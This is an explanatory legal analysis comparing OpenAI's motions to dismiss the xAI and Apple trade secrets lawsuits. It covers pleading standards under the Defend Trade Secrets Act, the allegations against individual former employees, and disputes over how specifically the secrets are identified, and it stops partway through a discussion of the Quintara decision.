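# OpenAI's defense against Apple's trade secrets suit compared with its defense against xAI's

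## The two lawsuits and the test a complaint must pass

*X.AI Corp. v. OpenAI* and *Apple Inc. v. Liu* are federal lawsuits in which a technology company accuses OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of gaining its trade secrets by hiring its employees. xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, filed the first in September 2025, and Apple filed the second in July 2026. OpenAI responded to both with a motion to dismiss, a request to end a case because the complaint states no valid claim even if its facts are true.

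Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit in February 2026 and dismissed it again, permanently, on June 15. About seven weeks later, OpenAI asked Judge Edward Davila, who has Apple's case in the same federal district, to dismiss that suit too. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* says the two cases "turn on almost identical questions", which is a fair description of the law. But the two plaintiffs alleged different facts against different sets of defendants, and at this stage of a lawsuit the outcome depends almost entirely on the alleged facts.

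### xAI's suit

xAI sued OpenAI alone. It had already brought a separate case against one of its departing engineers, Xuechen Li, in August 2025. The original complaint against OpenAI contained a claim under the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), the federal trade secrets law of 2016, and two claims under California law, for intentional interference and unfair competition. The interference claim had dropped out by the time Judge Lin ruled. The case ran as follows:

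- September 24, 2025: xAI sued in San Francisco, alleging that OpenAI had hired at least eight of its employees in a "hiring spree" meant to reach its confidential information, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025).
- October 2, 2025: OpenAI filed its first *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025).
- October 2025: About two weeks later xAI replaced its complaint with a longer one. On October 28 the court confirmed that the replacement had made OpenAI's motion moot, as Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI* recounts.
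- January 30, 2026: Judge Lin told the parties that she was inclined to grant OpenAI's motion "in full", according to Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). She heard argument on February 3.
- February 24, 2026: In a 15-page order, Judge Lin dismissed the case but gave xAI until March 17 to file a corrected complaint, as the Daily Journal reported in *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026).
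- March 9, 2026: She refused xAI's request for a six-month pause to investigate, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).
- March 2026: xAI filed its corrected complaint and OpenAI moved to dismiss once more, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).
- June 15, 2026: Judge Lin dismissed the case with prejudice, calling it "futile" to continue, as Reuters reported in *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).
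- July 2026: xAI filed a notice of appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI asked for $1 million in legal fees, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026).

The procedural record points to three xAI complaints, though press accounts differ on which one each order addressed. Law360 wrote in early February as though Judge Lin were about to rule on OpenAI's October motion. In June, Moreno (2026), in *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, wrote that xAI had updated its complaint "once previously". The First Amended Complaint replaced the original in October 2025, which made OpenAI's first motion moot. Sarah Tishler, a trade secrets litigator, wrote in *XAI V. OpenAI* (2026) that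 the February order dismissed the First Amended Complaint and that xAI had until March to file a second. Mealey's *Judge Dismisses xAI's Employee Poaching, Trade Secrets Claims Against OpenAI* (2026) also describes the ruling as addressing an amended complaint. The complaint xAI filed in March was therefore the Second Amended Complaint, which the June order disposed of. Moreno may have counted only the amendment xAI made after the February dismissal.

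So no judge ruled on the October 2025 motion. It is good evidence of how OpenAI began its defense, but Judge Lin's two orders decided later motions, which challenged more detailed complaints.

### Apple's suit

Apple sued more defendants than xAI did, naming five in its *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026). Two are former employees: Chang Liu, an electrical engineer who joined OpenAI in January 2026, and Tang Tan, a former Apple vice president who is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. The others are OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, its for-profit company, and io Products, a hardware venture that Tan co-founded and OpenAI acquired. Apple brings the DTSA claim against all five and the contract claims only against Liu and Tan, according to the law firm Lowenstein's *Apple's Trade Secret Claims Could Disrupt OpenAI's Hardware Plans*.

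In the February order, Judge Lin wrote that xAI might have misappropriation claims against a couple of its former employees, but OpenAI was the only defendant, so she dismissed the whole case. If Judge Davila finds no plausible claim against OpenAI, Apple could still have a case against the other defendants, Liu and Tan.

- February 2026: Apple wrote to OpenAI about its suspicions and, by Apple's account, got no reply.
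- July 10, 2026: Apple sued in the district's San Jose division.
- July 2026: Apple declined to have a magistrate judge handle the case, and it went to Judge Davila, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple's trade secrets lawsuit against OpenAI reassigned to new judge*.
- August 3, 2026: Apple said it had reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*.
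- August 5, 2026: OpenAI and its co-defendants moved to dismiss. They argued that Apple had shown no "protectable trade secret" and had not plausibly alleged misappropriation by anyone, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal of Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026).
- August 2026: Apple opposed the motion, calling it a mix of "distortion, speculation, and improper extrinsic evidence", according to MacRumors' *Apple Fires Back at OpenAI's Bid to Toss Trade Secrets Suit* (2026).
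- October 13, 2026: A judge ordered OpenAI to hand over some documents on a faster timetable, according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*.
- October 14, 2026: Judge Davila had both the motion to dismiss and Apple's request for a preliminary injunction on his agenda, according to Bloomberg's *Apple, OpenAI Head to Court in High-Stakes AI Trade Secret Fight* (2026). That day brought news that OpenAI had agreed not to use the disputed information, as Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*, reported.
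- October 29, 2026: News came of a case schedule under which the companies will not face off until July 2027, according to AppleInsider's *Apple and OpenAI won't face off over trade secrets until July 2027* (2026).
- November 30, 2026: Apple's latest known filing, with more detail on how and when it says the secrets left, drew coverage in AppleInsider's *Blatant theft of Apple's trade secrets by OpenAI* (2026).

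No ruling on the August 2026 motion had become public by early December 2026. Judges often set dates while such a motion is pending, so the schedule does not mean that OpenAI lost the motion.

OpenAI also changed lawyers. Munger, Tolles & Olson defended it against xAI, and Quinn Emanuel is defending it against Apple, according to Law360's *Quinn Emanuel To Rep OpenAI In Apple Trade Secrets Fight*. Any overlap between the two defenses is therefore not one firm reusing its own brief. The cases are still linked by the judges whose rulings OpenAI cited in the October 2025 motion, filed nine months before Apple sued. Docket numbers in this district end in the judge's initials, and OpenAI relied heavily on a decision marked RFL, for Rita F. Lin. It also quoted a 2023 ruling marked EJD, for Edward J. Davila, in Apple's earlier trade secrets suit against a company called Rivos.

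### What a plaintiff must plead under the DTSA

In the October 2025 motion, OpenAI said xAI had to allege that it owned a valid trade secret, that it had taken reasonable steps to protect it, and that OpenAI had misappropriated it. Section 1839 of title 18 of the United States Code contains the definitions.

Subsection (3) covers the first two. A trade secret can be almost anything a business knows, because the definition includes "all forms and types of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic, or engineering information". Source code, supplier lists and ways of finishing metal can all qualify. But the owner must have taken "reasonable measures to keep such information secret", and the information must have "independent economic value, actual or potential, from not being generally known" and not be easy for competitors to work out by proper means. A recipe that any competent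 engineer could work out from the finished product is therefore not a trade secret, even if confidentiality agreements cover it.

Subsection (5) defines two kinds of misappropriation. The first is acquiring a secret when the person "knows or has reason to know" that someone got it by improper means. The second is disclosing or using a secret "without express or implied consent". For this kind, the plaintiff must usually also show that the defendant used improper means to get the secret, or knew or should have known that it came through a person who had used them or who owed a duty of secrecy. A company therefore does not misappropriate a secret merely by innocently receiving a stolen file.

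Subsection (6) defines "improper means" to include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, electronic espionage, and "breach or inducement of a breach of a duty to maintain secrecy". The word "inducement" is important in both cases because it offers a way to hold liable an employer that never touched a file but got someone else to take it. The definition excludes "reverse engineering, independent derivation, or any other lawful means of acquisition". Hiring a competitor's engineer is lawful, even though the engineer brings knowledge from the old job. Most of the difficulty in these suits lies in distinguishing that from the taking of secrets.

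### Plausibility

In the complaint, a plaintiff has to make all of this plausible but does not have to prove it. The Supreme Court set this plausibility standard in two decisions.

In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone customers accused the big regional phone companies of agreeing not to compete with one another, relying mainly on the fact that the companies had all behaved alike. The Court held that this was not enough, because companies with similar interests may well behave alike without any agreement. *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) extended the rule to federal civil suits generally. Javaid Iqbal, a Pakistani man whom federal agents had detained in New York after the September 11 attacks, sued the Attorney General and the director of the FBI over a detention policy that he called discriminatory. A five-justice majority found that he had not pleaded enough facts about the two officials'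 own purpose. Both complaints described events that plainly happened but lacked enough facts to link them to the defendants' own wrongdoing. OpenAI told Judge Lin that xAI's complaint had the same defect.

Under *Iqbal*, judges first set aside statements that are only legal conclusions. They then assume that the remaining factual statements are true and ask whether those support a reasonable inference of liability. The facts must allow a judge to infer "more than the mere possibility of misconduct", a phrase OpenAI quoted from *Iqbal*.

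The assumption of truth makes sense because nobody has produced evidence yet. A judge who weighed the two sides' stories at this point would be deciding the case without witnesses or documents. The judge does not assume that conclusions are true, since otherwise every plaintiff could pass by copying out the statute and adding the defendant's name. The *Twombly* majority also worried that discovery (the compulsory exchange of documents and testimony), which follows if a case gets past this stage, can be expensive enough to push a defendant into settling a weak claim. One example of a conclusion is the sentence in xAI's original complaint alleging that OpenAI had "acquired" xAI's secrets "through improper means". The sentence is close to the wording of the DTSA and gives no date, file or recipient.

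xAI pleaded that sentence "on information and belief". Lawyers use the phrase when a client has reason to think something is true but no first-hand knowledge of it. OpenAI mocked xAI's "mountain" of such caveats, but there is nothing improper about the phrase. In *Soo Park v. Thompson* (2017) the Ninth Circuit accepted it where the defendant holds the relevant facts, or where other pleaded facts make the belief plausible. Apple uses a version of it too, for its allegation that OpenAI controlled io's daily operations. What the phrase cannot do is stand in for those other facts.

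This test is hard on plaintiffs. At the February hearing, xAI's lawyers argued that before discovery they would have no evidence of OpenAI urging anyone to steal, the Daily Journal reported. Judge Lin was not persuaded, and when xAI then asked for six months to investigate, she replied that it should have investigated enough before suing.

Suppose a battery maker called Northgate sues a competitor, Halden, over a secret coating recipe. Northgate pleads that an engineer named Ruiz knew the recipe, that it kept the recipe on a restricted server, that Ruiz left for a similar job at Halden at twice the salary, and that "on information and belief" Halden has misappropriated the recipe. Northgate loses because the judge sets aside the last statement as a conclusion, and the remaining allegations show only that someone who knew a protected secret changed jobs. That is lawful, even at twice the salary.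 Tishler explains that California courts do not accept the argument that someone in a similar job will inevitably use an old employer's secrets.

Northgate's complaint should survive if it also alleges a file transfer, even though Northgate has not yet proved anything. In this version, Ruiz copied the recipe, a document stamped "Northgate confidential", two days before leaving. In her first week at Halden she emailed it to her new manager, who told the factory to try it. Halden therefore has the secret, the stamp gave the manager reason to know where it came from, and the factory is using it.

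The harder case falls between those two. If Ruiz copied the file to her own laptop and Northgate can trace it no further, Northgate may well have a claim against Ruiz, but all it can allege against Halden is that Halden hired someone who stole the file. Judge Lin thought xAI's First Amended Complaint had alleged roughly that much against OpenAI and no more. Stanford law professor Mark Lemley made the same distinction on the day Apple sued. In Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), he said that hiring hundreds of Apple employees is not illegal in California, but that OpenAI has a problem if it proves true that they took confidential documents "and that OpenAI is using those documents."

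### Two kinds of dismissal

A plaintiff who fails this test usually gets another try. The federal rules let xAI replace its complaint once without permission within 21 days of OpenAI's motion, and it did so in October 2025. After that, a plaintiff generally needs the other side's consent or leave to amend, which is the judge's permission to file a corrected complaint. Judges are supposed to give leave freely. In February, Judge Lin gave xAI leave to fix the faults she had identified, but it could not add new claims or defendants without asking again.

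Dismissal with prejudice bars the plaintiff from bringing the same claim against the same defendant again, leaving an appeal as the main recourse. OpenAI had asked for this from the start, in its October 2025 motion, but got it only in June 2026, after xAI had failed to fix the complaint. The dismissal's finality also allowed xAI to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, where a reversal would revive the case.

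The August 2026 motion challenges Apple's first complaint, so even if Judge Davila grants it, the more likely outcome is dismissal with leave to amend. Apple could then use what it has learned since July, including the 11 further employees it named as a concern in August and the documents that the October order required OpenAI to produce. xAI had to write its last complaint without any discovery from OpenAI.

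## What xAI alleged and what Apple alleges

xAI and Apple both accuse OpenAI of hiring their people in order to get at their secrets, and neither has proved it at trial. The two sets of accusations differ most in what the former employees supposedly did once they had jobs at OpenAI. xAI's most detailed account of theft concerned an engineer who never worked there. Apple's main accusations concern two people who work there now, one of them a senior executive.

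The companies also had different evidence. Apple found messages that former employees had left on Apple-issued laptops, and it quotes them throughout its complaint. xAI could trace what its own engineers had copied, but it knew much less about OpenAI's conduct and pleaded much of that on information and belief.

### xAI's eight departures

Eight engineers and executives left xAI in quick succession in the summer of 2025, and nearly all of them went to OpenAI, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026). xAI alleged that OpenAI had planned the departures, picking out people who knew Grok's source code or xAI's methods of launching data centers and inducing them to break their duty of confidentiality. xAI said it discovered the campaign while investigating one of them, Xuechen Li, according to Claims Journal's *Musk’s xAI Accuses Rival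 OpenAI of Stealing Trade Secrets* (2025).

On October 2, 2025, OpenAI filed its first motion to dismiss and an answer, the document in which a defendant admits or denies each allegation. In the answer, OpenAI (2025) denied having any part in a theft but confirmed the dates of its job offers, so much of the chronology is undisputed.

### Xuechen Li

Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and helped develop and train Grok. xAI let him sell millions of dollars' worth of stock, and he received the last of the money on July 25, 2025. xAI alleged that he copied its trade secrets onto his own devices that day, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*.

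In the suit against OpenAI, xAI presented the copying as part of Li's recruitment. Its alleged sequence, as OpenAI recounted it in the October 2025 motion and the answer, ran as follows:

- July 13: Li gave OpenAI an interview presentation that contained confidential information. OpenAI was "unsatisfied" and "strung Li along" for more than a week.
- July 24: An OpenAI recruiter told Li over Signal, an encrypted messaging app, that she was sending him a link. xAI believed that the link led to a cloud storage location.
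- July 25: Li uploaded xAI's source code to a personal cloud account. He then copied it from there to his own laptop and had further talks with the recruiter.
- July 28: OpenAI sent Li a job offer, which he accepted by August 1.

xAI's theory depended on this order, because a job offer that follows a theft looks more like a payment for it. In one passage of the motion, OpenAI described Li as downloading the code after he had accepted the offer. Elsewhere in the same motion it put the alleged theft first, which fits the dates better.

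xAI alleged that OpenAI sent Li a link to cloud storage and that he uploaded the code to his own account a day later. It did not allege that he transferred the code to OpenAI's storage. OpenAI maintains that the folder held ordinary hiring paperwork and that the July 13 presentation never took place.

On August 28, 2025, xAI brought a separate suit against Li. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleged breach of his confidentiality agreement, misappropriation under the DTSA, violation of California's computer access law, and fraud. A judge granted xAI a temporary restraining order against him, and OpenAI revoked its offer. Li never became an OpenAI employee. According to heise online's *AI secrets*, the suit against him and an FBI investigation were still open when Judge Lin ended the case against OpenAI.

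### Jimmy Fraiture

Jimmy Fraiture, another xAI engineer, dealt with the same OpenAI recruiter, sometimes over Signal. He arranged to visit OpenAI on July 24, received an offer on July 29 and accepted it by the next day. xAI alleged that on July 31 he used AirDrop, Apple's wireless file-transfer feature, to copy source code and other confidential material from his xAI laptop to a personal device. Courthouse News Service reported that the files included a recording of a meeting in which Musk discussed xAI's product roadmap and commercial contracts. xAI also accused Fraiture of not being forthcoming about what he had taken.

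Unlike Li, Fraiture went to work for OpenAI, starting on September 2. xAI alleged that he kept the code for "at least a few weeks" and deleted it while on garden leave, the part of a notice period when an employee is paid but doesn't work. By xAI's account, he no longer had the code when he started at OpenAI, and OpenAI pointed out that xAI had not alleged that he passed it on before deleting it.

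### The finance executive and five others

xAI did not name the third person it focused on, a senior finance executive who had spent three months at the company. It alleged that he regarded its data center operations as its "secret sauce" and that he had taken a "data center-focused position" at OpenAI. (OpenAI noted that the executive's own words were about xAI's "data center team", meaning the people.) When he left, xAI asked him to sign a termination certificate, a form confirming that a departing employee has returned or deleted confidential material. He declined, in profane language. xAI called his move a "corrupt bargain" to exploit its information, but it did not allege in the original complaint that he had taken a single file.

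xAI also named five other people whom OpenAI had hired, again without alleging that they took anything. It had more to allege by the time of the First Amended Complaint. Two former employees admitted to keeping xAI work chats on their personal devices and later shared the information with an unidentified third party, Courthouse News Service reported. Another tried to open an internal xAI document about data center optimization after starting at OpenAI. That is the closest xAI came to what Apple alleges against Chang Liu, but the attempt failed.

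In its original complaint, xAI accused OpenAI, again on information and belief, of telling or paying all three men to steal, or of encouraging them in some other way. xAI cited no fact to support this accusation, such as a message from the recruiter asking for code. Gülen (2026) wrote incorrectly that the lawsuit did not claim that OpenAI had directed the employees' actions.

### How xAI's accusations changed

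xAI's First Amended Complaint, from October 2025, was 34 pages long plus exhibits. xAI used it to describe more fully what it considered secret: Grok's source code and training processes, the design of the computer clusters that run the model, xAI's methods of wiring, powering and cooling data centers, and business information such as vendor prices.

The law firm Beck Reed Riden also described much more damaging allegations in that complaint: that Li had used OpenAI's network to open the accounts holding the stolen code, that the finance executive had taken a data center expansion plan with him, and that OpenAI had built xAI's methods into its own training systems. This account is hard to reconcile with the rest of the record. Li never started work at OpenAI, and Judge Lin, ruling on the same complaint, found that it alleged no facts showing that any former employee had used stolen secrets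 there. The judge's description is safer to rely on, since the firm may have been summarizing broad assertions of the kind that judges set aside as conclusions.

xAI's March 2026 complaint concentrated on the presentation Li allegedly gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI alleged that OpenAI sought secrets about the July 2025 release of Grok 4, a new version of xAI's model, Reuters reported. The complaint's new facts were mostly about the hiring process. OpenAI had asked Li about his past projects and considered where he would fit best, according to Bloomberg Law. xAI also cited the first slide of his presentation as support, heise online noted. OpenAI objected that the new text focused on Li and the finance executive "and not on OpenAI's conduct", according to MLex's *OpenAI moves for dismissal of x.Ai's amended US claim* (2026).

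xAI's case began as an accusation about a hiring campaign but came to depend largely on one candidate's job interview. Job interviews are also central to Apple's case, though Apple alleges much more about them.

### The information Apple claims

More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI. Apple accuses OpenAI of using what they know to extract more secrets from current Apple employees and Apple's suppliers. It does not claim that hiring them was unlawful. Most of Apple's examples come from its own devices and systems, and it concedes that it has "virtually no visibility" inside OpenAI. The two companies are also business partners, and Apple builds ChatGPT into its own AI features, but Apple says their agreement has nothing to do with the suit.

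xAI's alleged secrets were about building and running AI models. Apple's are about making consumer hardware, and it sorts them into five groups:

- Hardware designs, including circuit specifications, unreleased products and product schedules.
- Manufacturing processes, including custom machinery, metal alloys and metal finishes.
- Component technologies developed with suppliers, such as batteries and displays.
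- Testing methods and data, including knowledge of approaches that Apple tried and rejected.
- Supply chain information, such as contracts and the identities of specialized suppliers.

Apple also claims that the way it coordinates all of this is a trade secret "in its own right".

### Chang Liu

Liu spent eight years at Apple, most recently as a senior electrical engineer on the iPhone, and left for OpenAI on January 22, 2026. Apple alleges that he ignored its requests to schedule an exit interview and kept at least one company laptop. Within hours of leaving, he told Yu-Ting Peng, a colleague still at Apple, "I still have another computer", which he planned to use to look at Apple information.

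Around February 9, Liu allegedly discovered that a login bug unknown to Apple still let him into its network storage. He wrote to Peng that this was "so funny". Over the next several weeks, while developing hardware for OpenAI, he downloaded dozens of files, many of them marked confidential. They included a compilation of technical files more than a thousand pages long and a presentation on which equipment could diagnose which faults in the main circuit boards of Apple's devices. Apple says that the bug affected a few other people, but that its server logs do not appear to show any of them taking confidential files. OpenAI has given its own account of Liu's access.

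Apple also alleges that Peng sent Liu frequent updates on current projects and vendor decisions for months. It says Liu advised her on how to copy files "to avoid trouble with the security team", told her which confidential material to study for her OpenAI interview, and asked her to move their conversations to LINE, a private messaging app. Peng, who is not a defendant, joined OpenAI in April 2026.

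These allegations are more serious for OpenAI than the ones about Li or Fraiture because Liu already worked there when he allegedly took the files. Apple has less evidence of what he did with them. It alleges that he used and disclosed the secrets for OpenAI's benefit, but it identifies no OpenAI design or document in which they appear. Apple writes that "only OpenAI and Mr. Liu know" all the ways they have exploited the files, and it expects discovery to reveal the others.

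### Tang Tan and the job interviews

Tan worked at Apple for 24 years and rose to vice president of product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch. He co-founded io in 2024, and OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it was buying the company for about $6.5 billion. Apple alleges that in his last months at Apple he met with OpenAI or its collaborators and began emailing himself information about Apple's suppliers.

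Apple's main accusation against Tan is about how he interviews its employees for jobs at OpenAI. He allegedly asked one candidate "What's the plan[?]" for an unannounced Apple product, referring to it by an internal code name. In another example, a candidate allegedly spent the hours before an interview taking screenshots and downloading files about a highly confidential project, which Tan then asked about. Apple also says Liu told Peng that an earlier candidate had "fumbled" Tan's questions about an unreleased product, and helped her prepare to do better.

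Tan also allegedly told candidates to bring hardware from their work at Apple for "show and tell". He mentioned batteries, circuit boards and shields in his instructions to one of them. Another candidate was surprised that people had brought parts and said he "didn't know we could take those from the office". Apple does not specify how many of these parts came from unreleased products, which leaves a gap because anyone can buy an iPhone already on sale and take it apart.

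Apple alleges that this was OpenAI's general practice as well as Tan's. It says OpenAI asked candidates to prepare a "Technical Deep Dive" with slides, to bring design files and prototypes, and to explain how they chose components and worked with vendors. Apple also says it has seen no sign that OpenAI tried to keep confidential information out of the interviews. These allegations go well beyond asking a candidate about past projects, which was most of what xAI alleged in March 2026.

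### Advice on leaving Apple

Apple accuses OpenAI of teaching new hires how to leave Apple without attracting attention. Tan allegedly had an internal Apple document, marked "Need to Know", that describes the security procedures managers follow when someone resigns. OpenAI staff allegedly called it "a checklist that Tang put together" and passed it to recruits who had not yet given notice. OpenAI also allegedly advised recruits not to reveal where they were going, to avoid the "dreaded walk out", in which Apple removes a departing employee immediately instead of allowing the usual two weeks of continued access. Recruits were also allegedly told to let OpenAI know "asap" if Apple asked them to sign anything at the exit interview.

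None of this is the taking of a trade secret in the ordinary sense, unless the checklist itself counts as one. Apple uses the checklist mainly to argue that Tan and OpenAI knew about Apple employees' confidentiality duties, because it refers to the confidentiality agreement those employees sign.

Apple also alleges that departing employees emailed engineering data and manufacturing documents to their personal accounts "at OpenAI's instruction or for its benefit". The words "or for its benefit" could cover an employee who took files to impress a new employer that hadn't asked for them or known about them.

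### Suppliers

Apple's most concrete allegation of use concerns a multi-step metal-finishing process, not recruiting. Apple developed the process and entrusted it to an outside partner, whose agreements with Apple forbid it to do that confidential work for other companies. Apple alleges that OpenAI, alone or with io, had the partner carry out the process for OpenAI after misleading it into believing that Apple had given permission. OpenAI allegedly received the finished products.

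Here Apple alleges that someone used a particular secret and that the result went to OpenAI. xAI alleged nothing comparable. Apple does not give a date or identify the person who misled the partner, but it does allege that Tan and other former Apple executives knew about the restrictions.

Apple gives less detail about an approach to another supplier, which works with Apple on manufacturing, including power and batteries. OpenAI allegedly used Apple's internal terminology to ask this supplier about specific confidential components that would help OpenAI build its own hardware. Apple does not allege that the supplier answered.

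### The 11 further employees

Apple had already alleged in July that the misconduct went beyond Liu and Tan, but Peng was the only other person it named. On August 3, it claimed that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information. That many cases could make it harder to dismiss Liu as a lone offender.

Apple's statement about the 11 carries limited weight for now. Apple made it more than three weeks after filing its complaint, and OpenAI's motion challenges the complaint, so Apple would need to amend before it could rely on the 11 as part of its pleaded case. "Kept or used" also covers a wide range of conduct, from never deleting an old file to building a product with it.

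### The differences that matter legally

The table covers the five people at the center of the two cases and is based on what the plaintiffs alleged.

| Person | Position | Works for OpenAI? | Did the plaintiff allege use at OpenAI? | Defendant in the suit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xuechen Li | Engineer at xAI | No; OpenAI revoked its offer | No; xAI alleged disclosure in an interview presentation | No; xAI sued him separately |
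| Jimmy Fraiture | Engineer | Joined September 2, 2025 | No; he allegedly deleted the files before starting | No |
| Finance executive | Senior at xAI; data center role at OpenAI | Joined after leaving xAI | Judge Lin found no facts alleging it | No |
| Chang Liu | Engineer | Yes, since January 2026 | Yes, but in general terms | Yes |
| Tang Tan | Chief hardware officer | Yes | Yes, including code names used in job interviews | Yes |

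## Whether the plaintiff has identified a trade secret

OpenAI's first argument is that Apple "has failed to demonstrate it owns a protectable trade secret", according to the August 2026 motion quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple hits back at OpenAI's bid to dismiss lawsuit*. If Judge Davila agrees, the DTSA claim fails against all five defendants, regardless of Liu's downloads or Tan's interviews.

### How much detail is enough

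A plaintiff has to describe its claimed trade secret precisely enough to distinguish it from what the industry already knows. Without that description, the defendant would struggle to show that it developed the same process independently or that every competitor uses it. The judge needs the description too, because the rest of the definition (value from secrecy and reasonable measures to keep it secret) applies to particular information, not to a company's knowledge in general.

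Northgate, the imaginary battery maker with the secret coating recipe, could easily describe its secret too broadly or reveal too much of it. "Coating technology" is too broad because it covers a whole branch of the industry. But if Northgate puts the ingredients and baking temperature in its public complaint, it has published the recipe. The sensible course is to plead that the recipe is for one particular layer of the battery, includes an additive competitors don't use, and is set out in full in a specific document. Northgate can ask to file that document under seal, so that the judge and the other side can see it but the public can't.

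The Ninth Circuit set out the federal standard in *InteliClear v. ETC Global Holdings* (2020). InteliClear, which made software for processing securities trades, accused a former customer of copying its database design. The court held that a plaintiff must identify its secrets with "sufficient particularity" and may not rely on catchall phrases or simply list categories. InteliClear still won the appeal because it had described parts of the database in a sealed declaration, and the court thought a jury could find that description sufficient. The court also tolerated wording that left InteliClear room to add more secrets later, because there had been no discovery yet.

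### OpenAI's attack on Apple's categories

OpenAI argued in August that Apple's alleged secrets are not specific, protectable information, according to MLex's *OpenAI calls Apple's US trade secret case 'rotten to its core'* (2026). In its August 26 reply brief, OpenAI wrote that Apple must connect three things "concerning the same information and the same Defendant": what the secret is, why it qualifies for protection, and how that defendant improperly acquired, disclosed or used it. OpenAI called what Apple had pleaded "vague categories and catch-alls", as 9to5Mac's *OpenAI renews push to get Apple's trade secret theft lawsuit tossed* reported, which is very close to the language of *InteliClear*.

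iClarified's *OpenAI Asks Court to Dismiss Apple Trade Secrets Lawsuit With Prejudice* (2026) lists four phrases that OpenAI singled out. Each comes from one of the five groups in Apple's complaint, and the table sets it beside the most specific related allegation that Apple makes.

| Phrase OpenAI attacked | Apple's category | Most specific related allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Component architecture | Hardware designs | Tan asked about an unannounced product by its code name; Apple does not describe the design |
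| Confidential testing data | Testing methods and data | Liu downloaded a presentation on making and testing main circuit boards |
| Proprietary manufacturing processes | Manufacturing processes | A partner performed Apple's multi-step metal-finishing process for OpenAI |
| Supplier relationships | Supply chain information | Tan emailed himself information about suppliers, whom Apple does not name |

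OpenAI has a point about the drafting. Apple introduces its categories by saying its trade secrets "include those described below", which leaves the list open. In its legal claim, Apple asserts ownership of secrets "relating to each category", which is broader still. A defendant reading those sentences alone couldn't distinguish Apple's secrets from ordinary knowledge of consumer electronics.

Some of the categories also cover information that isn't secret. Apple's complaint names Foxconn as its iPhone assembler and Luxshare and Goertek as established Apple suppliers, so the existence of a supplier relationship can't always be confidential. Competitors can see much of an iPhone's component architecture by opening one.

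Apple objected that OpenAI was trivializing its secrets "as mere 'supplier relationships'" and then asking whether all such relationships are confidential, 9to5Mac reported. The objection is partly fair, because the complaint also claims narrower secrets, such as contract terms, how Apple allocates work among suppliers, and the identities of specialized companies further down the supply chain. The complaint gives no examples of these, although publicly naming one of those companies would reveal what Apple says is secret.

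Apple is most vulnerable on its claim that the coordination of its suppliers and internal teams is itself a trade secret. The DTSA protects compilations, so a company can own a secret combination of individually well-known elements, but it still has to describe the combination. Apple describes this one as the way its supply chain, manufacturing expertise and component technologies "function together as an integrated whole", which covers most of what its hardware business does. Lowenstein viewed the complaint overall more favorably, saying that Apple defined its secrets broadly "but in considerable detail" and that the definitions were sufficient to form the outlines of trade secrets.

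### Whether Apple protected its information

OpenAI also disputes that Apple took reasonable measures to keep its information secret. In its motion, it argued that Apple encouraged employees to use personal iCloud accounts for work. In its reply, it pointed out that Liu's login still worked after he left and said that Apple employees had used his credentials to download documents, according to iClarified. OpenAI considers the alleged failure to protect the information enough on its own to defeat the trade secret claims.

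Apple lists many precautions in its complaint. Employees sign a confidentiality agreement and take a yearly course on business conduct. Apple limits project files to people working on the project, controls entry to its buildings with badges, and makes suppliers sign confidentiality agreements before they see anything. Apple also pleads that it cuts off network access when someone leaves and that it quickly fixed the rare bug that let Liu in.

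Apple should win this point on those allegations. The statute requires reasonable measures, and a company can take them and still have a security flaw. OpenAI would have a better argument if Apple routinely left former employees with access. OpenAI's *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026) called this "a common issue with Apple", but Apple pleaded the opposite, and Judge Davila has to accept Apple's version at this stage.

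### Apple's answer and the *Quintara* decision

In its August 19 opposition, Apple argued that its complaint "sufficiently identifies specific trade secrets" and cited earlier cases in which judges had accepted similar detail. It also argued that whether it has identified its secrets well enough is a "fact dispute" to be resolved later, at summary judgment (a ruling on the evidence without a trial) or at trial, MacRumors reported. Apple relied on *Quintara Biosciences v. Ruifeng Biztech*, a Ninth Circuit decision of August 12, 2025, for this second argument.

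*Quintara* arose from a difference between federal and California law. Under section 2019.210 of California's Code of Civil Procedure, a plaintiff suing under the California Uniform Trade Secrets Act (CUTSA) must identify its secrets with "reasonable particularity" before it can begin discovery about them. One purpose is to stop a company from looking through a competitor's files and then claiming whatever it finds as its own. The DTSA has no such rule, but many federal judges, especially in California, applied the state requirement to DTSA claims under various theories, according to Foley & Lardner's *Federal Trade Secret Plaintiffs Are Not Required to Identify Their Trade Secrets*.

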